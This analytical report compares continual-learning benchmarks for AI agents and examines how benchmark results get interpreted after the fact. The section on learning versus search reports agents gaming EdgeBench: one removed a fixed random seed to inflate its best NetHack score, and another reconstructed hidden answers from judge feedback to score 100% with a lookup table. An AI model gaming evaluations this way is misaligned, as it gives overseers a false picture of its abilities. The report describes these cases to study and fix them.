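Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, to review EBR-bench. The auditors reviewed the original version on 31 July, four days after the researchers replaced it. They considered the tasks "extremely well constructed" and found no particular flaws in them, but they did find a bug in the game software, which the researchers fixed on 27 August.

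They mainly criticized EBR-bench as a test of continual learning, concluding that it "may measure continual learning" but doesn't do enough to bring out what models can do. They made five suggestions.

| Suggestion | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run models without notes or compaction to isolate the effect of each | Partly adopted, through the ablated learning score | Models compact several times per playthrough, so turning both off would be impractical |
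| Make models reorganise their notes regularly | Declined | Organising notes is part of the ability under test |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Declined after trying 18 | Little effect for the added cost |
| Warn models before compaction and align it with breaks in the game | Declined | Coping with compaction is part of the ability under test |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, although the researchers found the idea compelling | Users are likely to have each developer's own method |

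The ablated learning score doesn't fully address the first criticism. A model could improve because of its notes or because compaction kept the right details in its summary, and the score can't distinguish between these causes.

The auditors had seen models leave contradictions in their notes and record irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies, so they wanted the models to reorganise their notes. But forcing models to do this might not have helped, since Zhang and colleagues found that repeated rewriting can make notes worse.

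The researchers' other refusals make sense for measuring what a customer gets without special preparation, but are harder to defend if the aim is to find out whether a model can learn at all. Unlike a person, the model can have most of its memory replaced by a summary in the middle of a turn. Epoch AI accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn. A clearly positive learning score is therefore more informative than a score of zero, which may only mean that the setup hindered the model.

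### Learn2Play Bench and rules that no one knows

EBR-bench depends on models knowing little about an existing game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this dependence by using 20 newly invented text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. In another, Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts or rejects.

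Models play 15 of the games five times each and the five hardest games ten times each. Half of the 20 games repeat exactly, so a model could improve by remembering a sequence of moves that worked. In the other half, the characters, objects or layout change but the rules stay the same, so the model has to apply what it learned to a new situation. Li and colleagues found that models could learn more slowly when the situation changed, and that this tended to affect weaker models more.

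To calculate learning gain, they subtract a model's average score in its first few games from its average in its last few. They use two games at each end of a series of five, and three at each end of a series of ten. Suppose a model scores 20, 30, 40, 55 and 65. Its learning gain is

(55 + 65)/2 − (20 + 30)/2 = 35

They also fit a straight line through all the scores to estimate the average improvement per game, which is 11.5 points in this example.

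The table shows some of the results. All the models used OpenCode, a harness for coding agents that lets them run commands and keep files.

| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
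| Top human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that Opus 5.5 scored highest but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. The two models' gains differ by only 2.2 points, and another result in the paper suggests that this gap is too small to mean much. Opus 5 had a learning gain of −5.1 when it kept no memory between games, although a player that forgets everything should neither improve nor get worse on average. Chance, or changes in the difficulty of the games, can apparently shift a gain by about five points.

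The runs without memory also provide the best evidence that models learned. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when it had complete records of its earlier games, and 0.3 without them. Opus 5 gained 11.4 points with the records and lost 5.1 without them. The records made a difference of about 16.5 points for both models. The games' hidden rules were new, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the improvement.

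Learning gain still leaves out what a model learns during its first game. If the model works out the hidden rule halfway through that game, much of its learning counts as skill.

The top human reached a higher peak than any model, but Opus 5.5 and Astra had higher averages and slightly larger gains. Li and colleagues selected the top people by peak score, which favours the humans when peaks are compared. The researchers also report that people tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less. The models often stopped exploring once they had found a strategy that partly worked, much as the models in EBR-bench stuck with one deck.

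An agent can learn a game's rules and still score badly because it lacks another skill. In a game called Haunted Inn, one agent worked out how to find safe rooms for its guests but didn't plan ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to stay.

The paper also reports that keeping complete records can work better than summarising them into rules. In Gemforge, a game about combining ingredients, an agent saw one combination fail and wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have succeeded. The advantage of complete records depends on the model. They beat the five other memory methods on every measure with Kimi K3, but other methods had higher peaks and slightly larger gains with Opus 5. Opus 5 did better still in OpenCode, where it could decide when to review earlier games or check a plan, with a gain of 21.3.

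### Slay the Spire

Epoch AI released another game benchmark, SpireClimb, in October. It uses the video game Slay the Spire and its sequel. In both, the player builds a deck of cards to fight a series of enemies. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

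This compares newer models with older ones, so it measures skill. The newer models could have gained all of that skill in training, since Slay the Spire is a popular game that people have written a lot about.

A team from Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions used the sequel to compare an agent with and without memory. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that never sees its full history. For each decision, its harness gives it the rules, summaries of earlier games and a library of tactical skills. The agent won 3 of 10 games without any of this memory and 6 of 10 with the skill library. If the library made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur more than a third of the time. Skills written by hand worked as well as those generated from templates, so the extra wins needn't have come from the agent's own experience.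 The agent's progress through the difficulty levels is better evidence of learning. It reached levels 6 to 8 when it updated its memory after each game, but only levels 2 to 4 when it didn't.

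## EdgeBench and the Continual Learning Exam: improvement during long professional tasks

In the first week of July 2026, two groups published results that seem to conflict. Epoch AI reported that models' scores stayed flat when they replayed a board game. Six days later, ByteDance Seed, an AI research group at TikTok's owner, reported that agents keep improving when they spend half a day on one task. Both groups tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

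*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteDance Seed's benchmark of 134 tasks, which include rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language, proving theorems in a form that software can check, and reconstructing a published physics analysis from raw data. The tasks for which experts recorded their effort took them an average of 57 hours each, and agents get at least 12 hours per task.

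The agent works on its own copy of the files and can test its work there any number of times. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, an error report or other feedback. The agent then revises and submits again. The agent's benchmark score at any time is its best result so far, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
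|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

### The log-sigmoid curve

The researchers ran each model three times on every task and averaged the results. They found that the average score follows a log-sigmoid, a curve that is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

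S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the number of hours the agent has worked. S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. For Opus 4.8 the fitted values are a ceiling of 55 points, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 0.93. The formula then gives

S(2) = 55 / (1 + (0.8/2)^0.93) ≈ 38.6

S(12) = 55 / (1 + (0.8/12)^0.93) ≈ 50.9

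The measured scores were 39.0 and 51.3. GPT-5.5 has a higher fitted ceiling (60) but a lower β (0.53), so its progress is more spread out. If both curves continued, it would overtake Opus 4.8 after about 55 hours, but this extrapolates far beyond the 12 hours of data. The researchers also warn that S_max isn't an absolute limit.

On average across the five models, the log-sigmoid accounts for 99.8% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.998). Many smooth rising curves would also fit well, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging 402 runs per model removes most of the noise. The researchers tried three other S-curves, which missed the data by about 0.40 points on average, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. Even a straight line in log time missed by only 0.72. The researchers accept that the data can't distinguish between the S-curves and say they prefer the log-sigmoid for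 theoretical reasons.

They also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest, with an error of less than one point for each model. This is a harder test, but there was little improvement left to predict. Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between the sixth and twelfth hours.

### How jagged runs make a smooth average

Individual runs can look very different from the average. ByteDance Seed's own summary, *EdgeBench* (2026), describes some agents that improve steadily, some that gain quickly and then stall, and some that are stuck for hours before a breakthrough.

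An invented example shows how such runs can average out to a smooth curve. Suppose an agent works on ten tasks, and its score on each one jumps from 0 to 100 when it solves the task. It has solved two tasks by 15 minutes, five by one hour and eight by four hours, so its average score is 20, then 50, then 80. These points lie exactly on a log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of one hour and a β of 1, even though no task's score rose gradually. The curve describes how long the tasks take, and it would be the same if the agent learned nothing from one attempt to the next.

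Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied a similar puzzle in tests where a model makes many attempts at each problem and needs to succeed only once. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if the attempts are independent. But the average over a whole set of problems follows a power law, which falls much more slowly. A regular pattern in the average can therefore come from repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty.

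Zhu and colleagues have another explanation. They model a task as a network of small parts, each worth some points, in which every part the agent has solved can help it solve others. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, progress follows

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve. In software, for example, the remaining bugs are much easier to find once the program runs.

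This is a plausible account of many single tasks. But the derivation extends it to the average by assuming that tasks reach their midpoints at about the same time and progress at about the same speed, which is doubtful because the individual runs vary so much. According to the paper's appendix, the average may still be smooth and S-shaped if the midpoints are widely spread, but the fitted values then describe the mix of tasks. The log-probit, one of the rival curves, fits almost as well and would also arise from a sweep through tasks whose difficulties follow a bell curve in log time. The shape of the curve is therefore poor evidence that agents learn.

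### Learning or search with feedback

An agent can raise its best score by trying many things and keeping whatever works. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the agent remembers nothing, its chance of having succeeded at least once is

1 − 0.9^k

after k attempts. This is 10% after one attempt, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

The researchers saw an agent exploit this while developing the benchmark. In a task based on the game NetHack, it removed a fixed random seed after working out that more variable results would improve its chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. In another task, on fluid flow, an agent used the errors the judge reported to reconstruct the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. It scored 100% with a lookup table, while the best submission based on physics scored 16.5%. This agent did improve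 through feedback, but only by learning the answers to that task. The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks and now limit how much the feedback reveals.

The physics reconstruction shows a more useful mixture of learning and search. GPT-5.5 had to recreate the published analysis of the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0. Of these submissions, 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came after feedback identified its model of the two merging black holes as the main weakness. GPT-5.5 then focused on that part and raised its score for it from 64 to 89. The part counts for 30% of the total, so this added about 7.4 points.

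The agent was clearly using what it had found out, because a blind search would have had no guidance on where to look. Its final solution was still narrow, scoring 95 on the signal from the Hanford detector and 57 on the signal from the Livingston detector. Someone who had learned a general method for cleaning up such signals would probably have done well on both. The researchers say that calibration and parameter search accounted for much of the score but did not produce a coherent method of analysis.

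### Wiping the agent's history

EdgeBench includes one control that wipes the agent's history. On 17 tasks, the researchers compared a continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour runs, deleting everything between attempts and keeping only the best result. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1, a difference of 6.9 points.

This comparison is the paper's best evidence that agents gain from experience, because both conditions had the same total time and luck can't easily explain the difference. The two-hour runs aren't quite a stateless baseline, though, because the agent could still learn from feedback within each one. The comparison therefore doesn't measure whatever the agent learned in its first two hours, when it makes most of its progress.

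The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the separate runs lost the agent's files as well as its memory. Some tasks involve thousands of lines of code, and an agent that must start again every two hours may run out of time to write them, however much it has learned. To separate the effect of losing files from that of losing memory, researchers could keep the unfinished work but delete the agent's notes, its conversation and the feedback it had received.

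In a smaller experiment on 14 tasks, the researchers restarted GPT-5.5 with an empty context at least every two hours, but kept its files, a progress log and the judge's feedback. It scored 43.4, against 42.6 in a continuous session. GPT-5.4 scored 27.6, against 26.1. So wiping the context didn't lower either model's score when the work and notes were kept. The experiment can't show whether the work or the notes mattered more.

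A longer context did help on a different set of 42 tasks. After two hours, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a context of 1 million tokens than with 200,000. After 12 hours, the gap had shrunk slightly, to 4.4 points. We would expect it to grow if the benefit came from remembering more experience, so the larger context may mainly have helped the agent take in the task at the start.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

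Zhu and colleagues define learning speed as the number of points an agent gains in two hours. To compare model generations fairly, they chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts had scored similarly, averaging about 7 points. They then tested models released from September 2025 onwards, with three runs per task.

Learning speed rose about eightfold, or three doublings, in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.5 in April. Based on these two models alone, the doubling time would be about 74 days. The paper's figure of about three months comes from a line fitted to the top two models at each release date.

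The newer models improved their work much faster, but "learning speed" is a questionable name for this. Suppose two programmers hand in equally rough first drafts and get the same list of bugs. The more skilled one will fix them sooner, even if both learn the same amount from the list. Choosing tasks with similar first scores controls for what the models could do immediately, but not for what they could do with two hours of work.

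The researchers point out that newer models didn't consistently submit more often, and that a larger share of their submissions set a new best score. This counts against the idea that the newer models were just making more guesses. But a more capable model would waste fewer submissions even if it learned no more from experience, so the finding fits both explanations. The researchers ran the history-wiping test only on Opus 4.8. Nobody has shown that the gain from accumulated experience doubled every three months, or that it grew at all.

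The trend can't continue for long on these tasks, because an agent that starts with 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93.

### Five levels of professional work

EdgeBench gives an agent one long task, but people at work have to use what they learned from one assignment in the next. The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tries to test whether agents can do this. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each of which is a sequence of five related assignments.

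In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old version of an open-source processor. At level 1 it compares the old version with the latest one and lists the bug fixes that matter to the team. At level 2 it uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter. It then adapts the fixes and checks the security of the result. Last, it writes a notice for customers about the remaining defects, which requires rerunning some of its earlier tests.

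An agent has to pass each level to reach the next. If it fails, all the remaining levels count as failures. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist it can't see. The researchers ran the exam in two ways. In one, the agent could submit once per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could try once more.

The best system was Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. With the second chance, it cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 28 of the 120 ladders, or 23.3%.

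### A system that learns nothing

These scores might seem to show how well the system builds on its experience. A simple check shows that they don't. Suppose a system has the same chance p of passing every level and learns nothing along the way. It completes a ladder with probability p⁵, so to complete 23.3% of ladders it needs

p = 0.233^(1/5) ≈ 0.747

The share of levels it would clear is then

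(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5 ≈ 0.45

A system with a constant 74.7% chance of passing each level would therefore complete 23.3% of ladders and clear about 45% of levels, which is close to the real result. The table compares the two in more detail.

| Level | Ladders cleared to this level, constant chance (%) | Ladders cleared to this level, Opus 5 (%) | Opus 5's pass rate among ladders that got this far (%) |
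|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 69.1 |
| 4 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 70.0 |

Opus 5's chance of passing wasn't actually constant, but it didn't rise steadily with experience either.

The median pass rate across all 17 systems did rise, from 55% at level 2, on ladders where the system had passed level 1, to 80% at level 5, on ladders where it had passed level 4. This rise may not be due to learning, because, as the researchers warn, the ladders that remain are increasingly favourable ones. For example, suppose a system that never learns has a 90% chance of passing each level on half the ladders and a 30% chance on the rest. It passes 60% of first levels. Most of the hard ladders then drop out, so it passes 75% of the second levels it reaches and 84% of the third.

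A system could also be getting better at the work even if its pass rate stays constant, because the average checklist grows from about 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. If a system satisfied each item independently and passed a 19-item level 74.7% of the time, it would pass a 37-item level only about 57% of the time.

Requiring a submission to pass every item also makes the results sensitive to grading mistakes, because a single item wrongly marked as failed can end a ladder. An AI agent does the grading. In a sample of 60 submissions, it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of the 732 items and disagreed on about 23.

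### No run without earlier experience

The researchers haven't published a comparison run in which the agent lacks its earlier experience. They say that resetting the system before each ladder, with everything else the same, would show how much it gains from what it kept from previous ladders.

Even that comparison would miss what an agent learns within a ladder. The exam could help measure this, because it lets an agent start at a later level with the necessary files supplied. Researchers could start one copy at level 4 this way and compare it with a copy that had worked through levels 1 to 3 of the same ladders. The files are needed because 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels, and a copy without them might fail only because a spreadsheet was missing.

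The paper does compare one submission with two. The second submission and its feedback raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of this gain would have happened without the feedback, because the agent had another try. A condition with two submissions and no feedback would show how much.

How much a model improved also had little to do with its score, so ranking models by improvement can give a different order from ranking them by score, as on Continual Learning Bench. Opus 5 gained 5.5 points, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2. Three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash gained 2.5, 8.3 and 9.5 points, although the third cleared fewer levels than the second with either number of submissions.

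### Why the results seem to conflict

EdgeBench and EBR-bench led to different conclusions about the same two models partly because they measure improvement differently. EdgeBench plots the best score so far, while Epoch AI averaged the final playthroughs when it launched EBR-bench. Suppose an agent plays a game ten times and scores 5, 7, 4, 8, 6, 9, 5, 4, 7 and 5. Its best score so far rises from 5 to 9, but its first two and last two games both average 6, so comparing early and late games would show no learning.

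An agent on EdgeBench also keeps its work. It can return to its best version after a failed experiment, and the bugs it has fixed stay fixed. In EBR-bench's board game, each playthrough restarts from the first day, and only the agent's knowledge can carry over. This is closer to the data engineer's situation, where each question is new but she keeps her understanding of the database. EdgeBench is more like giving her 12 hours to improve her answer to a single question.

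EdgeBench also gives much richer feedback. GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions of its gravitational-wave analysis, and the feedback distinguished between the components of its score. A model playing the board game doesn't get a list of the objectives that earn points, and it has to work out which of its many decisions made it lose. The Continual Learning Exam is in between, giving at most one hint per level.

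Models are probably more familiar with the work in EdgeBench too. Developers train coding agents to write programs, run tests and fix what fails, which is the kind of work Patel calls grindable. Epoch AI chose the board game in EBR-bench partly because it is obscure. An agent on EdgeBench may therefore already know how to improve its work and only need to find out what is wrong with it, while on EBR-bench it has to discover what good play looks like.

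These differences are large enough for both results to be correct. Opus 4.8 could use detailed feedback to improve a piece of software for 12 hours and still play its tenth board game no better than its first. Nobody has tested how much each difference contributes. Researchers could start by having an agent play one of EdgeBench's games repeatedly, with and without its history, and reporting the average score of its later games instead of its best score.

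## When a benchmark is said to have been right all along

In July 2026, people could cite EdgeBench as evidence that AI could learn from experience, or EBR-bench as a reason to doubt it. With so many tests available, people can easily decide which one to trust after seeing the scores.

After-the-fact vindication means claiming that a benchmark detected a capability after its scores have changed, without having said beforehand what change would count. Suppose scores on a continual learning benchmark double, and its designers announce that continual learning has arrived. If the scores had stayed flat, they could have blamed the harness or the models' poor notes, so it is unclear whether any result would have changed their minds.

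Conversely, people may decide after a high score that the test never measured the capability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) discusses an old complaint about this, known as the "AI effect". The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. Chollet, who introduced the first ARC test in the same paper, partly sides with the critics. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program may owe its skill to its programmers.

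This is a good reason to doubt that a chess program is intelligent, but the reason was just as good before any program won. A critic who accepted chess as a test of thinking until a computer passed it should admit that they were wrong about chess.

### What ARC's makers expected

The 2019 test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. In each one, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

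Chollet suggested that a system with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. He also warned that ARC might have shortcuts he hadn't foreseen.

The claims had grown bolder by June 2024, when Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a contest with over $1 million in prizes. The best score at the time was 34%. In its announcement of 11 June, ARC Prize (2024) wrote that a solution would, at a minimum, allow for programs that "perfectly and reliably generalize". It also said that scaling up language models would not enable them to learn new skills, and that researchers needed new designs that could learn at test time, while working on a problem.

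A day later, ARC Prize (2024) answered critics who thought the test was irrelevant to real work. It said that beating the test was "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI, and that a solution would at least fix the errors and inconsistency that made users distrust AI.

In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, an interview from the week of the launch, Patel asked what it would mean if the biggest model scored 80% within a year. Chollet doubted this would happen. If it did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles might still be relying on memory. He thought a clean solution would probably be "a huge milestone" but not AGI in itself. Knoop expected the test to last for years.

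### What they said after o3

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported results for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and its test "a critical benchmark for detecting such breakthroughs".

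| Subject | Before o3 | After o3 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Beating ARC is necessary but not sufficient | ARC is "not an acid test", and o3 isn't AGI |
| What success requires | Learning at test time, not more scale | o3 succeeded by searching at test time |
| Timing | Probably years | About six months |
| Reliability | A solution would generalise perfectly | o3 fails some very easy tasks |
| How the model trained | Matters to what a high score means | OpenAI shared few details |

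ARC Prize had said in June that a solution would fall short of AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it said so again in December.

The prediction about what success would require also holds up fairly well. A larger model of the GPT-4 type could have refuted it by scoring 85%, and none did. In late October, ARC Prize had already linked recent gains in the contest to techniques like those behind o1, o3's predecessor. But in December it wrote that o3 "proves that architecture is everything", while admitting it could only speculate about how o3 worked. Its theory was that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning. It applied that theory to o3 because of the score, so the score can't also confirm it.

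The claim about reliability held up poorly. ARC Prize had picked 85% as high enough to consider the test solved, and o3's larger run passed that mark without generalising perfectly. ARC Prize could reply that this run was not a solution because it far exceeded the limit on computation. That fits its decision to keep the contest open. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) also still called the test unbeaten in *ARC Prize 2024*, which they revised in January 2025. But then the run that counts is the one that scored 75.7%, which missed the 85% target.

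Outsiders couldn't check whether o3 met Chollet's condition about training. OpenAI said it had trained the tested version on 300 of the public training puzzles, or 75%. The 2019 rules allowed this, and 300 is far fewer than millions, but ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. *ARC-AGI-2*, a later paper on the test's successor, reports that the released version scored 53% on the original test at medium effort.

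The December post also mentions that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private puzzles. An ensemble combines many programs that people wrote or tuned for this one test, so its score is weak evidence that it could adapt to anything else. If specialised engineering can reach 81%, a high score doesn't by itself show general ability.

ARC's makers had therefore predicted roughly what kind of system would succeed, but they shaped their account of o3's general abilities to fit the result.

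### Why a prediction can count for more

Philosophers call building a theory to fit known results accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why prediction seems better. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right.

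Both say the same thing about the last toss, but the second person is much more believable. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so she almost certainly has some way of knowing. The first person has shown only that he can remember what he saw.

John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought they appealed to people because anyone who proposes a theory before the results usually has other good reasons for it. He argued that those reasons support the theory, and that a lucky guess gains no support from being made before the results. This is the best objection to preferring predictions, because facts fit a theory equally well no matter when someone proposed it.

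*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests a position between the two. It proposes that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means adjusting a theory so closely to the data that it captures accidents as well as real patterns. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own.

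An example from the philosopher Colin Howson shows that accommodation can be harmless. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black comes entirely from the data, and the data still support it very well, because only one number was adjusted to fit 1,000 observations.

Someone who claims that a benchmark has detected continual learning can usually choose among benchmarks, harnesses, reasoning settings and thresholds, and may have only one or two new models to explain. One remedy is to hold back some of the data. ByteDance Seed's researchers did this when they fitted their EdgeBench curve to only the first 6.5 hours, so the later scores couldn't influence the fit.

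### Hypotheses that come after the results

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named a related practice HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". A researcher sees the results, thinks of a hypothesis that explains them, and writes the paper as though the hypothesis had come first. Readers then wrongly believe that the hypothesis passed a test. *State of the field*, a review of the debate on prediction, discusses a scientist who does this and cites the view that it is similar to fabricating results.

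The best objection to a rule against forming hypotheses after the fact is that it would throw away the many good ideas that come from unexpected results. The harm comes from hiding that the hypothesis came after the results, and a researcher can avoid it by saying when the idea came and then testing it on new data.

People who say a benchmark was right all along need not be dishonest. Designers who never made a definite prediction have nothing to misreport, and they may sincerely remember expecting roughly what happened. Readers can check that memory only if the designers wrote down something specific and dated it.

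### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. A written mathematics exam, for example, may partly measure reading if the people taking it are still learning the language. Even predicting the scores correctly doesn't remove this problem, since designers can be right about a score and wrong about what produced it.

Chollet listed "Test validity is not established" among ARC's weaknesses in 2019. He used "validity" to mean how well scores predict performance outside the test, which is one common way to check whether a test measures the right thing. He wanted large studies of people, followed by studies of whether AI systems that did well on ARC were also more useful.

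ARC Prize is more confident on an undated page, stating that success "truly reflects the system's ability to learn and generalize". It argues that the puzzles need so little knowledge that knowledge can't explain a high score. This helps rule out one explanation, but it doesn't replace the studies Chollet wanted. For continual learning, such a study could check whether the systems with the largest gains on a benchmark also improve fastest during months of real work.

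The best objection to demanding construct validity is that researchers have no agreed measure of continual learning to compare a benchmark with, or even an agreed definition. A critic could therefore use that demand to reject every test that an AI passes, which would be the reverse of vindicating a benchmark after the fact.

A modest reading of the scores avoids most of this difficulty. On the podcast Epoch After Hours, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, discusses GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. He says models that do well on it may not be able to do a scientist's job, but they can at least answer other questions of that kind. Similarly, a positive learning score on EBR-bench is good evidence that a model can learn this game through its notes, but claims about office work need separate evidence.

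### One jump among 20 benchmarks

Suppose researchers maintain 20 benchmarks that have something to do with continual learning. In any quarter, each has a 10% chance of a sudden jump for reasons unrelated to learning, such as a new harness or better perception. If the jumps are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Someone who waits to see which benchmark jumps will therefore have something to announce in most quarters. The chart they show readers may be the same as one from someone who named the benchmark in advance and had only a 10% chance of a false alarm.

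Epoch AI reports that scores on real benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem unrelated. Burnham recalls that jumps in scores came in clusters, first around GPT-4, then with reasoning models, and again when coding agents began to work well.

In an invented example, a new kind of model comes out in one quarter out of ten, and each benchmark then has a 55% chance of jumping. In the other nine quarters the chance is 5%, so the average is still 10%.

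| What happens in a quarter | Independent jumps (%) | Clustered jumps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one benchmark jumps | 88 | 68 |
| At least five benchmarks jump | 4 | 10 |

Clustering makes false alarms less likely to occur singly and more likely to occur together. If scores on five benchmarks rise at once, they may look like five independent pieces of evidence for continual learning when a single, more capable model caused all five increases.

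### How far a jump should change a belief

The value of a jump also depends on how often it would happen without the capability. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that learning on the job has arrived, and thinks a particular benchmark has a 90% chance of jumping if it has. If f is the chance of a jump when it hasn't, then after a jump the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

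If false alarms occur 30% of the time, this is 0.18/0.42, or 43%. If they occur 5% of the time, it is 0.18/0.22, or 82%. The score and the person's starting opinion are the same in both cases. A benchmark's designers can therefore make a jump much more convincing by ruling out other causes, for example with a control run that has no memory.

If the person would accept a jump on any of the 20 benchmarks as a sign that learning has arrived, the false alarm rate is 88%. Even if learning's arrival would certainly cause a jump on at least one benchmark, seeing a jump raises the probability that it has arrived only from 20% to about 22%.

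Explaining away a flat score also weakens the evidence from a later jump. If a real learner has a 90% chance of producing a jump and other systems have a 30% chance, a flat score lowers the probability that a system is a real learner from 20% to about 3%. Someone who believes the system learns might object that the harness is so restrictive that a real learner would have only a 40% chance of a jump. In that case, a flat score lowers the probability only to 18%, but a jump raises it only to 25%. This applies to EBR-bench, because its auditors thought its setup held models back. Anyone who dismisses its early scores for that reason can't also treat a later rise as strong evidence, unless the setup has improved.

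Likewise, doubters who cited scores under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that models couldn't learn can't decide after a high score that the games had nothing to do with learning. They can still point to a specific fault they discovered later, and say what it implies for the low scores as well.

### What the makers of the 2026 tests said in advance

The five main benchmarks of 2026 came with different amounts of explanation about how to read their scores.

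| Benchmark | What its makers set out | What else could raise a score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | How a model compares with people in actions per level | Clearer perception, retained reasoning, practice on similar games |
| Continual Learning Bench | Gain over a run without history | An unusually low baseline run |
| EBR-bench | Scores over repeated games, next to an expert's | Better play from the first game, memory settings |
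| EdgeBench | Best score so far over 12 hours | More attempts, greater skill |
| Continual Learning Exam | Levels passed in a row | Greater skill at every level |

ARC-AGI-3 had the clearest target, since a score near 100% means an AI plays about as efficiently as people. The foundation changed the human baseline in April, when the best models were still below 1%, so it can't have been reacting to a high score. The second harness is harder to judge because it came after OpenAI's complaint, and Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% show how much the choice of harness affects the result. As with o3, the foundation didn't claim the result was AGI.

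The dates are mostly evidence against the charge that ARC Prize replaces its test whenever an AI beats it. ARC Prize says it had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, and it announced in the o3 post that it had started on a third test with a new format. Chollet had already criticised ARC's fixed puzzles in 2019, when he proposed letting the solver ask for new examples and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 applies a similar idea by counting the solver's actions.

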